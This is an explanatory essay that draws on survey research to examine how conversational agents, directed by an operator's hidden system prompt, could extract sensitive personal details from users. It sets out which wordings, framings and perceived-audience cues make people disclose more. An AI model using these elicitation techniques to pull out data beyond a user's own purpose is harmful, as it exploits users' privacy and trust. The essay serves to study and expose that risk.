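# What survey science reveals about conversational agents extracting sensitive disclosures

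## How surveys ask questions people would rather not answer

A person who has lost their job asks a chatbot for help with applications. The chatbot offers to improve their résumé and asks how old they are, what their last job paid and whether any health problem limits the work they can do. Each question is plausibly related to finding a job. The person may answer all of them without wondering who will hold the answers or whether they were necessary to improve the résumé.

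A conversational agent is a program that holds a dialogue with a person. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a conversation. The person or company that deploys the agent, called its operator, writes standing instructions for the model, known as the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. An operator can use the system prompt to make a résumé-writing agent collect ages and salaries, and to the user those questions look just like the ones the résumé requires. Extraction is questioning meant to obtain personal information beyond what the person's own purpose in the conversation needs.

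Survey researchers have studied for decades how to ask for sensitive information, because they need figures on income, drugs, sex, health and crime from people who would often rather not say. The German General Social Survey has asked respondents whether they ride public transport without a ticket, drive drunk, shoplift or lie on their tax forms. Its American counterpart asks about infidelity and paying for sex. In 1958, the sociologist Allen Barton published a tongue-in-cheek note on how an interviewer might ask a man whether he has killed his wife. Serious work since then has examined why people hold back, what they do instead of answering, and how researchers can detect this.

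### What makes a question sensitive

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) distinguishes three things that can make a question sensitive: intrusiveness, threat of disclosure and social desirability. Most questions combine them, so it helps to look for cases where only one applies.

A question is intrusive when a culture treats its subject as private, whatever the true answer is. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, gives sexual preferences, health and income as examples. A schoolteacher on a published pay scale may feel that a stranger has no business asking about their salary, even though it is lawful and respectable and anyone could look it up.

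Threat of disclosure is the worry that an answer could reach someone else and have consequences such as a lost job, a family quarrel or prosecution. Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, gives the US social security number as an example. A thief can use the number to open accounts in its owner's name, even though it is neither shameful nor intimate.

Social desirability concerns how an answer looks to other people, and social desirability bias is the tendency to report oneself as more respectable than one is. Even on a topic as harmless as library cards, some people without one will claim to have one, because society thinks well of readers. Krumpal reports that respondents understate drug use, smoking, abortion and welfare income, and overstate voting, recycling, seat belt use and religious participation. The size of the error also depends on how many people have something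 to misstate. Library cards leave more room for overstatement than voting does, because only a minority of adults have one.

Yan separates questions that are sensitive to ask from questions that are sensitive to answer. Almost everyone minds being asked about income or sexual partners, but a question about marijuana troubles only people who have used it. When the job seeker's chatbot asks about health, a healthy user risks nothing by answering, while a user with epilepsy has to decide on the spot what to reveal. Judging the question by how most users react would overlook the person it puts at risk.

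Researchers gauge sensitivity partly by counting how many people skip a question. In the three rounds of the German survey that Krumpal tabulates (1990, 2000 and 2006), between 20.7 and 26.2 percent of respondents gave no figure for household income, while at most 0.4 percent gave no age. Researchers also ask people directly. Krumpal describes an online study in which Coutts and Jann had 2,075 Germans rate various offenses. Their score combined how many people thought an act was wrong with how many thought most people would be uncomfortable admitting it. Shoplifting scored 79 percent and infidelity 73, compared with 43 for marijuana and 22 for riding without a ticket.

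Numbers like these may not hold in a new setting. Survey respondents hardly mind giving their age, but a 59-year-old looking for work has good reason to care who sees it. Lee and Renzetti, whom Krumpal cites, argued in 1993 that sensitivity depends less on the topic itself than on the relation between the topic and the social context in which someone raises it.

### From the question to the answer

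The usual account of how respondents think when they answer a question comes from Roger Tourangeau, in a paper in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*. He worked through the example of asking whether a respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks.

1. The respondent has to understand the question. Some people take "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, others count back fourteen days.
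2. Then comes recall. Two similar visits can merge into one in memory, or a visit can drop out altogether.
3. Judgment follows. A respondent who remembers a visit but not its date must decide whether it falls inside the period, and emotionally striking events tend to seem more recent than they were.
4. Last, the respondent gives an answer, and may edit it first. People leave things out to avoid embarrassment, and they invent things to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

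Real people take shortcuts. Tourangeau noted that some respondents decide to refuse before they search their memory, and others choose an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. Models of the response process also divide it differently. The one that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong presents makes editing a separate step, after the respondent has fitted a private judgment to the available options. That version is useful here because it marks the point where a person knows the answer but has not yet given it.

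Sensitivity affects survey answers mostly when respondents decide what to report. Tourangeau and Yan concluded from the survey evidence that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and largely situational. Respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. Misreporting falls as interviews become more private, which suggests that bad memory is not the main cause, since privacy doesn't change what a person remembers.

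Not all editing is a calculated lie. Krumpal also discusses self-deception, in which respondents give false answers mainly to convince themselves and protect their self-image. Privacy would do little to prevent that. Yan describes editing as deliberate and only sometimes automatic.

A simple equation keeps editing apart from ordinary error. Krumpal writes a respondent's answer as

A = T + b + e

where T is the true value, b is a bias that pushes respondents in a common direction, and e is random error. Over many answers the random errors cancel out. The bias stays. Income shows how many things can feed into both terms. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, imagined a respondent who hides racetrack winnings from the family, forgets some dividends, does not think of gifts as income, guesses at tips, and then adds a bit to impress the interviewer. Only the hiding and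 the boasting are editing in the sense that matters here.

In Stocké's model, which Krumpal sets out, the bias occurs only when the respondent wants approval, sees some risk of a bad reaction because the setting is not private, and expects different answers to get different reactions. The model multiplies these three factors, so if any one of them is zero, the person tells the truth. Krumpal cites a survey on racial attitudes that fits this pattern. For chatbots, the model implies that a user who believed nobody would ever see or judge the answer would have no social reason to edit it.

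People have several ways to avoid answering a sensitive question truthfully. Some stay away from a survey once they learn its subject, and Yan notes that people with something to hide are especially likely to do so. Others take part but skip the question or abandon the questionnaire halfway, as the Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology's *Tipsheet* (2020) points out. Others give a vague answer, which is less conspicuous. In the German survey, 14 to 23 percent of respondents gave no usable answer about how they would vote. That figure includes "don't know" answers, and nobody can tell from it how many respondents were undecided. People can also lie, and researchers can't distinguish a lie from a truthful answer just by looking at the response.

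### How researchers find the missing truth

Researchers can't tell from an answer alone whether it is a lie, so they need another way to detect false answers. The most common is the split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups get different versions of the same question. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in answers between large groups must come from the question. Yan reports one such experiment by Tourangeau and Smith (1996) on the number of sexual partners in the past five years. Respondents who chose from a list ending at "5 and more" averaged 2.62 partners. Those who wrote in their own number averaged 3.12, and those with a list running up to "100 and more" averaged 5.33. Some of that gap may come from how the averages were calculated, because the short list doesn't distinguish five partners from fifty. But the experiment shows that the form of a question can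 change the answers considerably.

An experiment like this cannot show which figure is right, so researchers use record checks, which compare what people report with official files. In *Who Is Telling the Truth?*, Preisendörfer and Wolter (2014) asked 495 people with a criminal conviction whether they had one. Only 63 percent admitted it. The rate was 67 percent by mail and 58 percent face to face, an effect of mode, the way a question reaches a person. The results also complicate Stocké's model. A respondent's general need for approval made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other factors, while the perceived desirability of the trait did. This suggests that what a person is hiding may matter more than their general need for approval.

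Record checks have a trap of their own, which Kent Marquis worked out in another of the papers that Tourangeau and colleagues contributed to the collection. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 have stayed in a hospital in the past year, and that the survey and the hospital files compare like this:

| | File shows a stay | File shows no stay |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports a stay | 55 | 10 |
| Person reports no stay | 5 | 30 |

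A researcher who interviews only the 60 patients in the hospital files will find that five fail to report their stay, and will conclude that the survey underestimates hospital stays by about 8 percent. But the full table also includes ten people who falsely report a stay, and a check on patients alone cannot catch them. In total, 65 people report a stay and 60 had one, so the survey overestimates the rate by five percentage points.

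Preisendörfer and Wolter's sample is one-sided in the same way, since everyone in it had a conviction. This hardly weakens their main finding, which is about how often people with a conviction deny it, but it means that the 37 percent denial rate cannot be used to estimate the error in a general survey.

Official records to check answers against are seldom available, so most studies use a rule of thumb. If people tend to hide a behavior, researchers assume that the version of the question with the higher admission rate (the share of people who say yes) is more accurate, because few people confess to, say, shoplifting they never did. For things people like to claim, such as voting, they assume the version with the lower rate is more accurate.

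That logic has broken down in some well-documented cases. In 2021 Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model, a technique meant to protect respondents by hiding their individual answers. The respondent gets a sensitive question together with an innocent one, for instance whether their mother's birthday falls in January or February, and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. If p is the known share of people for whom the innocent answer is yes, and π the unknown share with the sensitive trait, then the share who should reply "same" is

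λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

and the researcher can solve for π without learning anything definite about any one person:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Wolter and Diekmann asked questions to which almost everyone's true answer is no, such as whether the respondent has had Chagas disease, a tropical infection, or has received a donated organ. They surveyed 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, giving some people in each survey the crosswise version. It produced estimates of 5 to 15 percent for traits that almost nobody had. One cause was careless answering. Someone who clicks at random replies "same" half the time, which pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. If a tenth of respondents do this, a true rate of zero is estimated as 5 percent. Another cause was that the innocent questions did not always have the yes rates that the formula assumed. Under the rule of thumb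 that higher estimates are more honest, the crosswise model would have looked like the better method.

Direct questions did much better, drawing false admissions from 1.8 to 3 percent of respondents in the Swiss panel, and from 0.7 to 1.6 percent once the researchers excluded people who had rushed through the survey. So the rule seems reasonably safe for a plain question about conduct that nearly everyone disapproves of. It is much less safe when the procedure is confusing or people are in a hurry. It gives no guidance when people might misreport in either direction, like Sudman and Bradburn's respondent, who had reasons both to hide income and to inflate it. Likewise, a chat transcript with more personal details may contain more truth, or it may contain guesses that the user typed to get past a question.

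### What a chat leaves out

All these methods rely on fixed questions. Everyone in one group of a split-ballot experiment gets the same words in the same order. A conversational agent composes its questions as it goes, partly from what the user has just said, so two users rarely get the same interview. There is also no comparison group unless a researcher sets one up.

Survey interviewers also explain who wants the answers and why, and respondents consent to being questioned. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a résumé may have consented only by clicking to accept the terms of service, and the operator's reasons for a question can be in a system prompt that the user will never read.

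Surveys can offer confidentiality more easily than conversational agents can, because researchers have little interest in any one respondent. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes survey experiments as a way to estimate features of a group rather than of specific people, so researchers can delete the names once they have the totals. An agent that helps one person needs that person's details, and the operator may store them with an account. An ethics committee also usually reviews academic surveys and can remove a question or require a better safeguard, whereas an operator can change an agent's system prompt in an afternoon without anyone else's approval.

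*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) points out that even good data protection does not make respondents fully candid, since embarrassment and the fear of sanctions remain. People may be more guarded where these protections are missing, but only if they notice the absence, and a user absorbed in a job application may not.

The case for applying survey findings to chatbots rests on the editing step, in which people decide what to say. Like a survey respondent, a user who meets a sensitive question has to understand it, remember, judge and decide what to say, and has much the same reasons to hold something back. If users edit their answers as respondents do, whatever makes respondents edit less should make users edit less too. Researchers could then use decades of survey experiments to predict which ways of asking draw out the most, and anyone reading the conversations would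 know what to look for. The analogy is weakest on motive. A respondent gets next to nothing for an answer, whereas a user wants a job, a diagnosis or company, and might hand over the information to get that help however the agent words its question. Only experiments with actual chatbots can settle how much this difference matters. In one such trial, 502 people talked to agents, some of which were built to collect personal data.

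## Who the person thinks is listening

If people edit their answers because they worry about how someone will react, they should edit less when nobody seems to be there. Survey researchers have tested this many times by keeping the questions the same and replacing the interviewer, first with paper forms and then with computers.

### Admitting things to a screen

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, compared three ways of interviewing 339 adults in Cook County, Illinois, with households assigned at random. Some respondents answered an interviewer, who read the questions from a laptop and typed in the replies. Others read the questions on the laptop and typed their own replies. The rest also used the laptop themselves, but a recorded voice read them each question through earphones. Whenever respondents had the laptop, the interviewer stayed nearby with instructions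 to do paperwork and not look at the screen.

| Percent who said yes | Interviewer asks | Screen only | Screen and recorded voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, ever | 44.8 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| Cocaine, ever | 11.3 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Oral sex, past five years | 51.5 | 64.6 | 75.3 |
| Anal sex, past five years | 4.8 | 9.8 | 20.2 |

The gaps for marijuana and both sexual practices were statistically significant, but the cocaine gap was not, with only about a hundred people in each group.

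Women reported between 16 and 88 percent more sexual partners on the laptop than to an interviewer, depending on the period in question and whether they heard the recorded voice. Men who only read the questions reported 10 to 46 percent fewer. We would expect this pattern if men add partners to impress an interviewer and women leave some out. The pattern was much stronger among respondents who had just read statements disapproving of casual sex, and it was not statistically significant across the whole sample. Still, it suggests that privacy reduces overreporting as well as underreporting.

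The answer lists in this experiment greatly changed the average number of partners reported. The short list's coarse top category does not explain the gap, because respondents who picked a range then gave an exact number.

A laptop was present in all three groups, so the machine alone cannot account for the differences. Tourangeau and Smith describe an experiment by Jared Jobe and colleagues with 1,000 Chicago women that more fully separated the effect of the computer from the effect of answering alone. Some women answered an interviewer and others answered alone, and each group was split between paper and computer questionnaires. Answering alone clearly changed the responses, especially to questions about sex, while the computer made little difference.

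People may still disclose slightly more on a computer than on paper. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 48 samples, about 125,000 people in all, from experiments in which people filled in the questionnaire themselves on paper or on a screen. Admissions of things like drug use, shoplifting and paid sex were more common on a screen, with a ratio of 1.19. If 20 percent of people admit something on paper, about 23 or 24 percent would admit it on a screen. An effect that small is easy to miss in a single experiment, which may be why Jobe's team saw so little difference.

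In the American studies in the collection, the screen's advantage was larger for heroin and cocaine than for smoking and drinking. It was also larger when people answered alone (a ratio of 1.61) than when other test takers sat nearby (1.18), after adjustment for other features of the studies. Most people are presumably alone when they talk to a chatbot.

Two limits matter for chatbots, though. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, another meta-analysis, found almost no difference between paper and computer versions of personality tests, mental health scales and measures of social desirability bias itself. People seem more willing to admit cocaine use on a screen, but they describe their own character about as flatteringly as they do on paper. The second limit is anonymity. Gnambs and Kaspar left out studies in which researchers could link answers to a named person,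 because earlier work had found the effect only in anonymous surveys. Someone logged in to a paid chatbot account is not anonymous, even if they feel anonymous.

However, disclosure may depend on how private people feel their answers are. In one experiment that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, respondents considered paper and computer equally anonymous but expected their answers to stay more private from other people on the computer.

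### Whether the extra admissions are true

Record checks suggest that at least some of the extra admissions are true. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) compared recent university graduates' answers about flattering and unflattering parts of their academic history with the university's files. The researchers randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated call or a web questionnaire. Graduates revealed more sensitive information on the web than to the interviewer, and their web answers matched the files better. The automated call fell in between. The researchers could also use the files to check whether graduates with poor records avoided one mode more than another, which they could not have learned from the answers alone.

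The same experiment adds to Yan's distinction between questions that are sensitive to ask and questions that are sensitive to answer. Whether graduates considered a question sensitive depended partly on what their own record contained and partly on the survey mode. The mode can apparently change how private a subject feels before the person has decided what to say.

Other checks also suggest that people answer more truthfully on a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a study in which reports of risky sex predicted infections better when people gave them to a computer with recorded audio than to an interviewer. In another, answers about drug use matched drug tests somewhat better when given on a computer than on paper. But they also cite Lelkes and colleagues (2012), who found that anonymity made people report more undesirable behavior and made the reports less accurate. People who feel accountable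 to nobody may also take less care. So there is a good case that people are more truthful with a screen than with an interviewer, but a weaker one that anonymity in general makes them more truthful.

### Cues that calm people without making them safer

People typing into a web page can't see who will read their answers, so they have to guess from what is on the screen. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) tested whether a page's appearance could change what people admit, even when it is a poor guide to the risk of disclosure. The study left out consent forms, which might have put all the participants on guard.

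In their second experiment, 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University answered 15 intrusive yes-or-no questions on laptops on campus. All knew that university researchers were running the survey. Some saw a page with the university crest and the title "Carnegie Mellon University Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors", some saw a plain page, and others saw a page with a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red. On average, students admitted to 17 percent of the behaviors on the official page, 21 percent on the plain one and 28 percent on the silly one. The difference between the official and plain pages could have been chance. The silly page therefore seems to have relaxed people, and the official one did little to alarm them.

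The gaps on some questions were wide. On the silly page, 45 percent admitted trying to peek at someone else's email, compared with 29 percent on the official page. For secretly watching someone undress, the figures were 20 and 5 percent.

When a separate group of 30 students compared screenshots, they rated the silly page much less secure than the official page, 7.5 against 20.9 on the researchers' scale. Yet students who had just answered questions on the silly page reported less concern about privacy than the others did. How at ease people feel on a page can apparently differ from how secure they judge it to be.

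The third experiment tested whether a page that asks "How BAD Are U???" makes bad behavior look fun, so that people boast. The 180 students also rated how intrusive each question was and how "cool" each behavior was. Students on the silly page again admitted more in response to intrusive questions, 33 percent against 26, but not in response to tame ones. They did not rate the behaviors as cooler. They rated the questions as slightly less intrusive, 2.1 against 2.2 on a four-point scale, but that difference is probably too small to explain the whole effect.

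The fourth experiment tested whether a brief reminder that people steal information online would remove the effect. The researchers recruited 769 people on and around two neighboring campuses and excluded those who had taken the survey before. Before the survey, half took an unrelated quiz on recognizing phishing, emails that trick people into giving away passwords or card numbers. The rest took a quiz on endangered fish. After the fish quiz, people admitted to 33 percent of the behaviors on the silly page and 29 percent on the official one. After the phishing quiz, the look of the page made no difference.

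The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 7, and then to 4 in the largest experiment. All three experiments came from one team, and nobody checked the answers against records. The silly page also didn't make people more willing to identify themselves than the official page did. In the second experiment, 38 percent gave an email address on the silly page, about the same as on the official one, compared with 19 percent on the plain page. The later experiments found no difference in how often people gave email addresses.

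Promising people confidentiality can make them less willing to complete a questionnaire, according to work by Frey (1986) and by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) that John and colleagues cite. A kept promise makes answering safer, but hearing it also gives the person a reason to worry. These findings concern willingness to respond, not the honesty of the answers. Even so, a chatbot operator that clearly explains how it protects conversations might learn less from its users than one that offers no protection and doesn't mention the subject.

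### Cues that did not hold up

Researchers have been unable to reproduce some findings that small cues change disclosure. One was that people reveal less when questions are in a hard-to-read font, perhaps because the effort makes them more careful. If true, a designer could protect people by changing the typeface. *Is it the Typeset or the Type of Statistics?* reports five attempts to confirm the finding, one with 390 people online, one with 93 students on tablets, and three with 89, 61 and 59 students on paper that copied the original study exactly. The difficult font reduced disclosure in only one of the five.

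The original analysis used a paired test, which is meant for measurements that belong together in pairs, while the new studies used a test for two independent groups. When the researchers ran the paired test on the data from every study, only the original data supported the effect. They concluded that the effect might have come from the choice of test.

In 2005 Rasinski and colleagues gave people a vocabulary task that, for some of them, included words related to honesty as a hidden reminder. Those people then admitted more undesirable behavior than the others. Later teams, including Pashler, Rohrer and Harris in 2013, could not reproduce this result.

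Removing the interviewer has changed people's answers in many experiments over several decades, and in some of them records confirm that the answers became more accurate. There is much less evidence that the look of a web page affects answers. A forecast about chatbots should therefore be based mainly on whether people think someone is there, and treat page design as a possible influence on that belief.

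### Is a chatbot a form or an interviewer?

A text chatbot is like a form in that no person is visibly waiting for the answer, but like an interviewer, it responds to what the user says and asks follow-up questions. The survey findings suggest that users will admit embarrassing facts fairly readily if the chatbot seems more like a form to them, but will edit their answers if it seems more like an interviewer.

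The best-known early evidence favors the form. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency studied people who talked to a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, responses depended on whether people believed a human was observing them, not on whether one was. The study predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of how people react to an agent that converses fluently. But it separates the effect of believing someone is there from the effect of someone being there. Comparing interviewers with forms cannot do this, because respondents who see an interviewer correctly believe that someone is there.

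A recorded voice alone does not seem to make people feel judged the way an interviewer does. Tourangeau and Smith's respondents admitted more when they heard one through earphones. The graduates who took an automated call were less forthcoming than those on the web, but across the studies that Gnambs and Kaspar pooled, audio made no reliable difference.

Giving an agent a face might lead people to tell it more. In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026) built a survey agent that looks and sounds like a person on a video call, with a language model composing its follow-up questions. Eighty people in the UK answered two psychological questionnaires and discussed their answers either with this agent or with a text chatbot. People gave more detailed and informative answers to the agent with a face, but they were no more satisfied with it, partly because of delays between turns and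 partly because some found it eerie.

Krajcovic and colleagues hoped that a humanlike agent would make participants feel closer to the researchers and more accountable, so that they would take the questions seriously. In research on sensitive questions, however, feeling accountable to somebody is also a reason to hide things. The questionnaires in this experiment were not about drugs or crime, so the experiment could not show whether accountability had that effect.

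Krajcovic and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and Broadbent (2025) that tested animated agents asking about subjects such as tobacco use and sexual behavior. Humanlike agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information. The agents followed fixed scripts and most participants were students, so the result may not carry over to a fluent chatbot talking to a middle-aged patient. If it does, it resolves much of the apparent conflict, because people can talk more about themselves while still withholding facts that would embarrass them.

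The number of words in a person's answers is a poor measure of how much sensitive information an agent has extracted. A single "yes" to a question about drug use may reveal more than a long answer about daily life. On present evidence, people probably treat a plain text chatbot more like a form when admitting embarrassing facts, and more like an interviewer when deciding how much detail to give. Making the chatbot more human could lead people to give more detail but admit less. One of the trials described later directly compares a chatbot with a web form.

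### What people already tell chatbots

Users tell chatbots a lot about themselves even when no operator has set out to collect it. *'AI is from the devil.'* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people, both chatbot users and non-users. Users said they often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions. They rarely shared account credentials or details that identify them, and they had fewer privacy concerns than non-users.

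The task itself must require some of this sharing, since a person who wants advice about back pain has to mention it. But users also seem to worry more about theft than about intrusion, because they hold back what a thief could use, such as a password, and share more freely about personal subjects such as health and income. If the account already contains a name or a payment card, keeping the name out of the chat protects very little, because the operator can still connect the health problem to the person.

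Using a chatbot may make people less worried, or worried people may avoid chatbots. Either could explain why users are less concerned, and the survey data cannot establish which is right. Non-users' answers give limited support to the second explanation, since a large majority said they had no need or opportunity to use a chatbot. Users still have some concerns, and half said they would be willing to stop for privacy reasons, such as a data leak.

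Technical knowledge doesn't seem to make people share less, either. Respondents who used online chatbots and also ran a language model on their own computer, where conversations can stay on the machine, tended to share more with the online services than other users did. Zufferey and colleagues connect this to the fact that these respondents used the online services more often and for more purposes.

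All these figures are self-reported, and people embarrassed about what they told a chatbot may not want to tell a survey either. The survey also does not show who users thought was listening. Its results are consistent with people having little sense of an audience, but equally consistent with people knowing about the audience and deciding that the help was worth the disclosure.

An operator can store a transcript, have employees read it or pass it to another company while the user sees only a text box. The survey evidence predicts that users will disclose more when an agent seems to have no audience, whatever its true audience is. The increase should be largest for facts that people would hide from an interviewer and close to zero for harmless ones. Experiments can test this by changing what users believe about the audience and keeping everything else the same. If users learn partway through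 that employees read the conversations, they should begin to hold back, even though the employees were reading all along.

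## How the wording of a question changes what people admit

An operator can make users less guarded by rewording a question, without changing who seems to be listening. For example, a nonvoter may find it easier to answer honestly when asked "A lot of people couldn't get to the polls in November. Did you vote?" than when asked "Did you vote in November?"

Two versions of a question differ only in framing if they ask for the same fact but word or introduce the question differently. One test is whether a respondent with a perfect memory and nothing to hide would give both versions the same answer. In the equation A = T + b + e, where A is the answer and e is random error, framing doesn't change the true value T, so if the average answer changes, the bias b must have changed.

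Some well-known techniques fail this check. Yan lists the advice to ask whether people have "ever, even once" taken something from a store without paying. A woman who stole a candy bar at twelve would truthfully say yes to that and no to a question about the past year, so a higher admission rate would not show that the wording had relaxed anyone. Asking how many of a person's friends cheat on their taxes is a different question, although researchers sometimes use the answers to guess at the person's own conduct. Familiar words are a borderline case. Yan mentions "booze" as an alternative to "liquor", but many Americans use "liquor" only for spirits, so a beer drinker could honestly answer the two questions differently.

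### Offering an excuse

A forgiving introduction makes an embarrassing answer look acceptable before the respondent has to give it. The Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology contrasts a plain question about voting with one that first mentions people who weren't registered, were sick or didn't have the time. A nonvoter who hears the second version can say no without looking like a bad citizen, because the interviewer has already given reasons for not voting.

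Forgiving wording should work better for some worries than for others. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) distinguish three motives for misreporting: fear of material consequences such as a fine or lost benefits, concern about what others will think, and the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. They recommend forgiving wording mainly for the last. An excuse can ease shame, but it doesn't stop an insurer from reading the answer. A kind introduction should therefore have more effect on a chatbot user who is merely embarrassed about smoking than on one who fears a higher premium.

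The experiments give this technique only modest support. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Belli and others in which face-saving answer options made reports of voting somewhat more accurate. Improved accuracy is better evidence than a change in the totals alone. But Bursztyn and colleagues also cite Näher and Krumpal (2012), who tried forgiving wording in questions about voting, infidelity, drunk driving and antidepressant use. Neither the forgiving wording nor a more permissive context consistently changed the answers compared with a simple direct question.

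Forgiving wording can also backfire. In another study in the same review, Kaplan and Yu (2015) found that this wording made a subject seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers. Promises of confidentiality carry a similar risk.

Many forgiving introductions also combine several reassurances. The Duke guide, for example, suggests introducing a question about school zoning and race by saying that race makes many people uncomfortable, that no answer is wrong, and that the respondent may decline to answer. If people answered this version more candidly than the plain question, researchers would have to test each part separately to learn which one made the difference.

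### Saying that everybody does it

Barton's humorous 1958 note on asking a man whether he has killed his wife includes what he called the "everybody" approach. The interviewer remarks that many people have been killing their wives lately and asks whether the respondent happens to have killed his. The joke works because the reassurance is obviously false, but the same device became standard survey advice for asking about behavior that really is common. Krumpal notes that most textbook recommendations about wording rest on survey practice rather than experiments.

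In 1997, Thomas Holtgraves and colleagues tested introductions such as the suggestion that almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at some time. Yan tabulates the results as ratios. A ratio of 1.20 means the estimate was 20 percent higher with the introduction than without it, and a ratio below 1 means it was lower.

| Topic | Ratio in each study |
|---|---|
| Academic cheating | 1.31, 1.68, 1.67 |
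| Illegal drug use | 1.20, 0.60 |
| Drunk driving | 0.90, 1.63, 0.72 |
| Vandalism | 1.71, 1.24 |
| Shoplifting | 0.77, 0.96 |
| Littering | 1.05 |

Eight of the thirteen comparisons went in the expected direction and five went the other way. Only admissions of cheating and vandalism clearly rose every time. For drug use and drunk driving, the introduction seemed to raise admissions in one study and lower them in another, which could reflect chance or differences between the studies. A researcher who had run only the second drug study would have concluded that telling people everyone does something makes them less likely to admit it.

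The pattern may arise because some of these claims are easier to believe than others. A student can easily believe that most students have cheated, but someone who hears that almost everyone shoplifts may suspect that the questioner wants something and become more careful. The ratios fit this explanation, but Holtgraves's comparisons don't establish it.

Peter and Valkenburg (2011), in *The impact of "forgiving" introductions on the reporting of sensitive behavior*, tested a milder introduction that says only that people differ. They asked 3,802 people aged 12 to 89 about sexual media. Some respondents first read that some people use erotic or pornographic material often and others rarely or never. Overall, the introduction made no difference, although a random half of a sample this large is enough to reveal even a fairly small effect.

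Among respondents aged 12 to 25 who tended to give socially desirable answers, those who had read the introduction reported more use. The introduction changed little among people over 25. It may have reassured the young people who most needed it, but someone eager to give the right answer may also take it as a hint about what that answer is. Krumpal mentions a comparable problem in surveys of drug use, where adolescents appear to exaggerate at school, among their peers, and to underreport at home. A young person who wants approval may therefore report more use without being more honest.

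Catania and others (1996), cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, found that supportive wording increased reports of sexual behavior usually considered taboo. In one introduction, which Yan reproduces, they told respondents that some people report one sexual partner, some two or more, and others hundreds. This reassures people that any answer is acceptable, but it also makes them think of a very large number.

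### Asking how often instead of whether

A questioner can also ask how often someone has done something without first asking whether they have. The sex researcher Alfred Kinsey and his staff interviewed thousands of Americans this way in the 1940s. Kinsey's colleague Wardell Pomeroy interviewed Pat Sheffield, whose recollection PBS published. He stood behind her to avoid eye contact and asked how often she did various things. Sheffield, who had not yet been kissed, told him she had never done them or asked what he was talking about, but she still thought the method was clever.

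Asking "How often have you done this?" instead of "Have you ever done this?" lets people who have done it give a number without first confessing. The questioner also seems to take the behavior for granted, so denying it means contradicting them, which takes more effort than admitting it.

That extra effort can also produce false answers from people who aren't hiding anything. Yan's example, from Knäuper (1998), is a question about how many times the respondent has witnessed a crime in the past ten years. Someone who has seen none can say zero, but they may instead assume that the researcher expects at least one, search their memory, and count a shouting match outside a bar. Someone else in a hurry may type "once or twice" just to move on.

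A little algebra shows why the totals can't distinguish these outcomes. Let p be the share of people who have done something, m the share of those people who deny it, and f the share of everyone else who falsely admit it. The admission rate is then

a = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Imagine that 200 out of 1,000 users have misused sleeping pills. Asked plainly, half of them admit it, and so do 1 percent of the other 800, for a total of 108 admissions. An agent then asks another 1,000 similar users how often they take more than the prescribed dose, and 160 give a number above zero. Here are two ways that could happen:

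| | True admissions | False admissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| Presuming question, more people tell the truth | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Presuming question, more people guess or go along | 100 | 60 | 160 |

The wording produces 52 more true admissions in the second row, and 52 more false admissions but no more true ones in the third. The admission rate is 16 percent in both cases, so only an outside check, such as pharmacy records, could show whether the additional admissions were true.

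False admissions make up a larger share of all admissions as the behavior becomes rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 users had misused the pills, the 7.5 percent false-admission rate in the third row would produce about 74 false admissions, compared with at most 20 true ones.

When people are asked directly about undesirable behavior, false denials are usually a bigger problem than false admissions. Bursztyn and colleagues found this across the studies that compared answers with the truth about each person. In one study of businesses in Uganda, 85 percent of those that evaded tax denied it. These results give good reason to suspect that a plain question misses many true admissions, but they don't apply to a question that makes agreement the easiest reply.

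Hard evidence on presuming questions is scarce. Yan reports measured effects for survey modes and forgiving introductions but gives only an example of this technique. Support for it comes largely from the experience of interviewers like Pomeroy, who could also hear when someone had no idea what he meant. Designers of a web form that won't accept zero can't detect that confusion from the form alone.

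### Numbers that suggest what is normal

Respondents also pick up hints from the answers on offer. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's list ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". About 16 percent of the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38 percent of the second.

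Few people keep count of how much they watch, so they have to estimate. They seem to assume that the researcher put typical amounts in the middle of the list of answers and unusual amounts at the ends. Someone who thinks they watch about as much as everyone else then picks an answer near the middle, whichever list they have.

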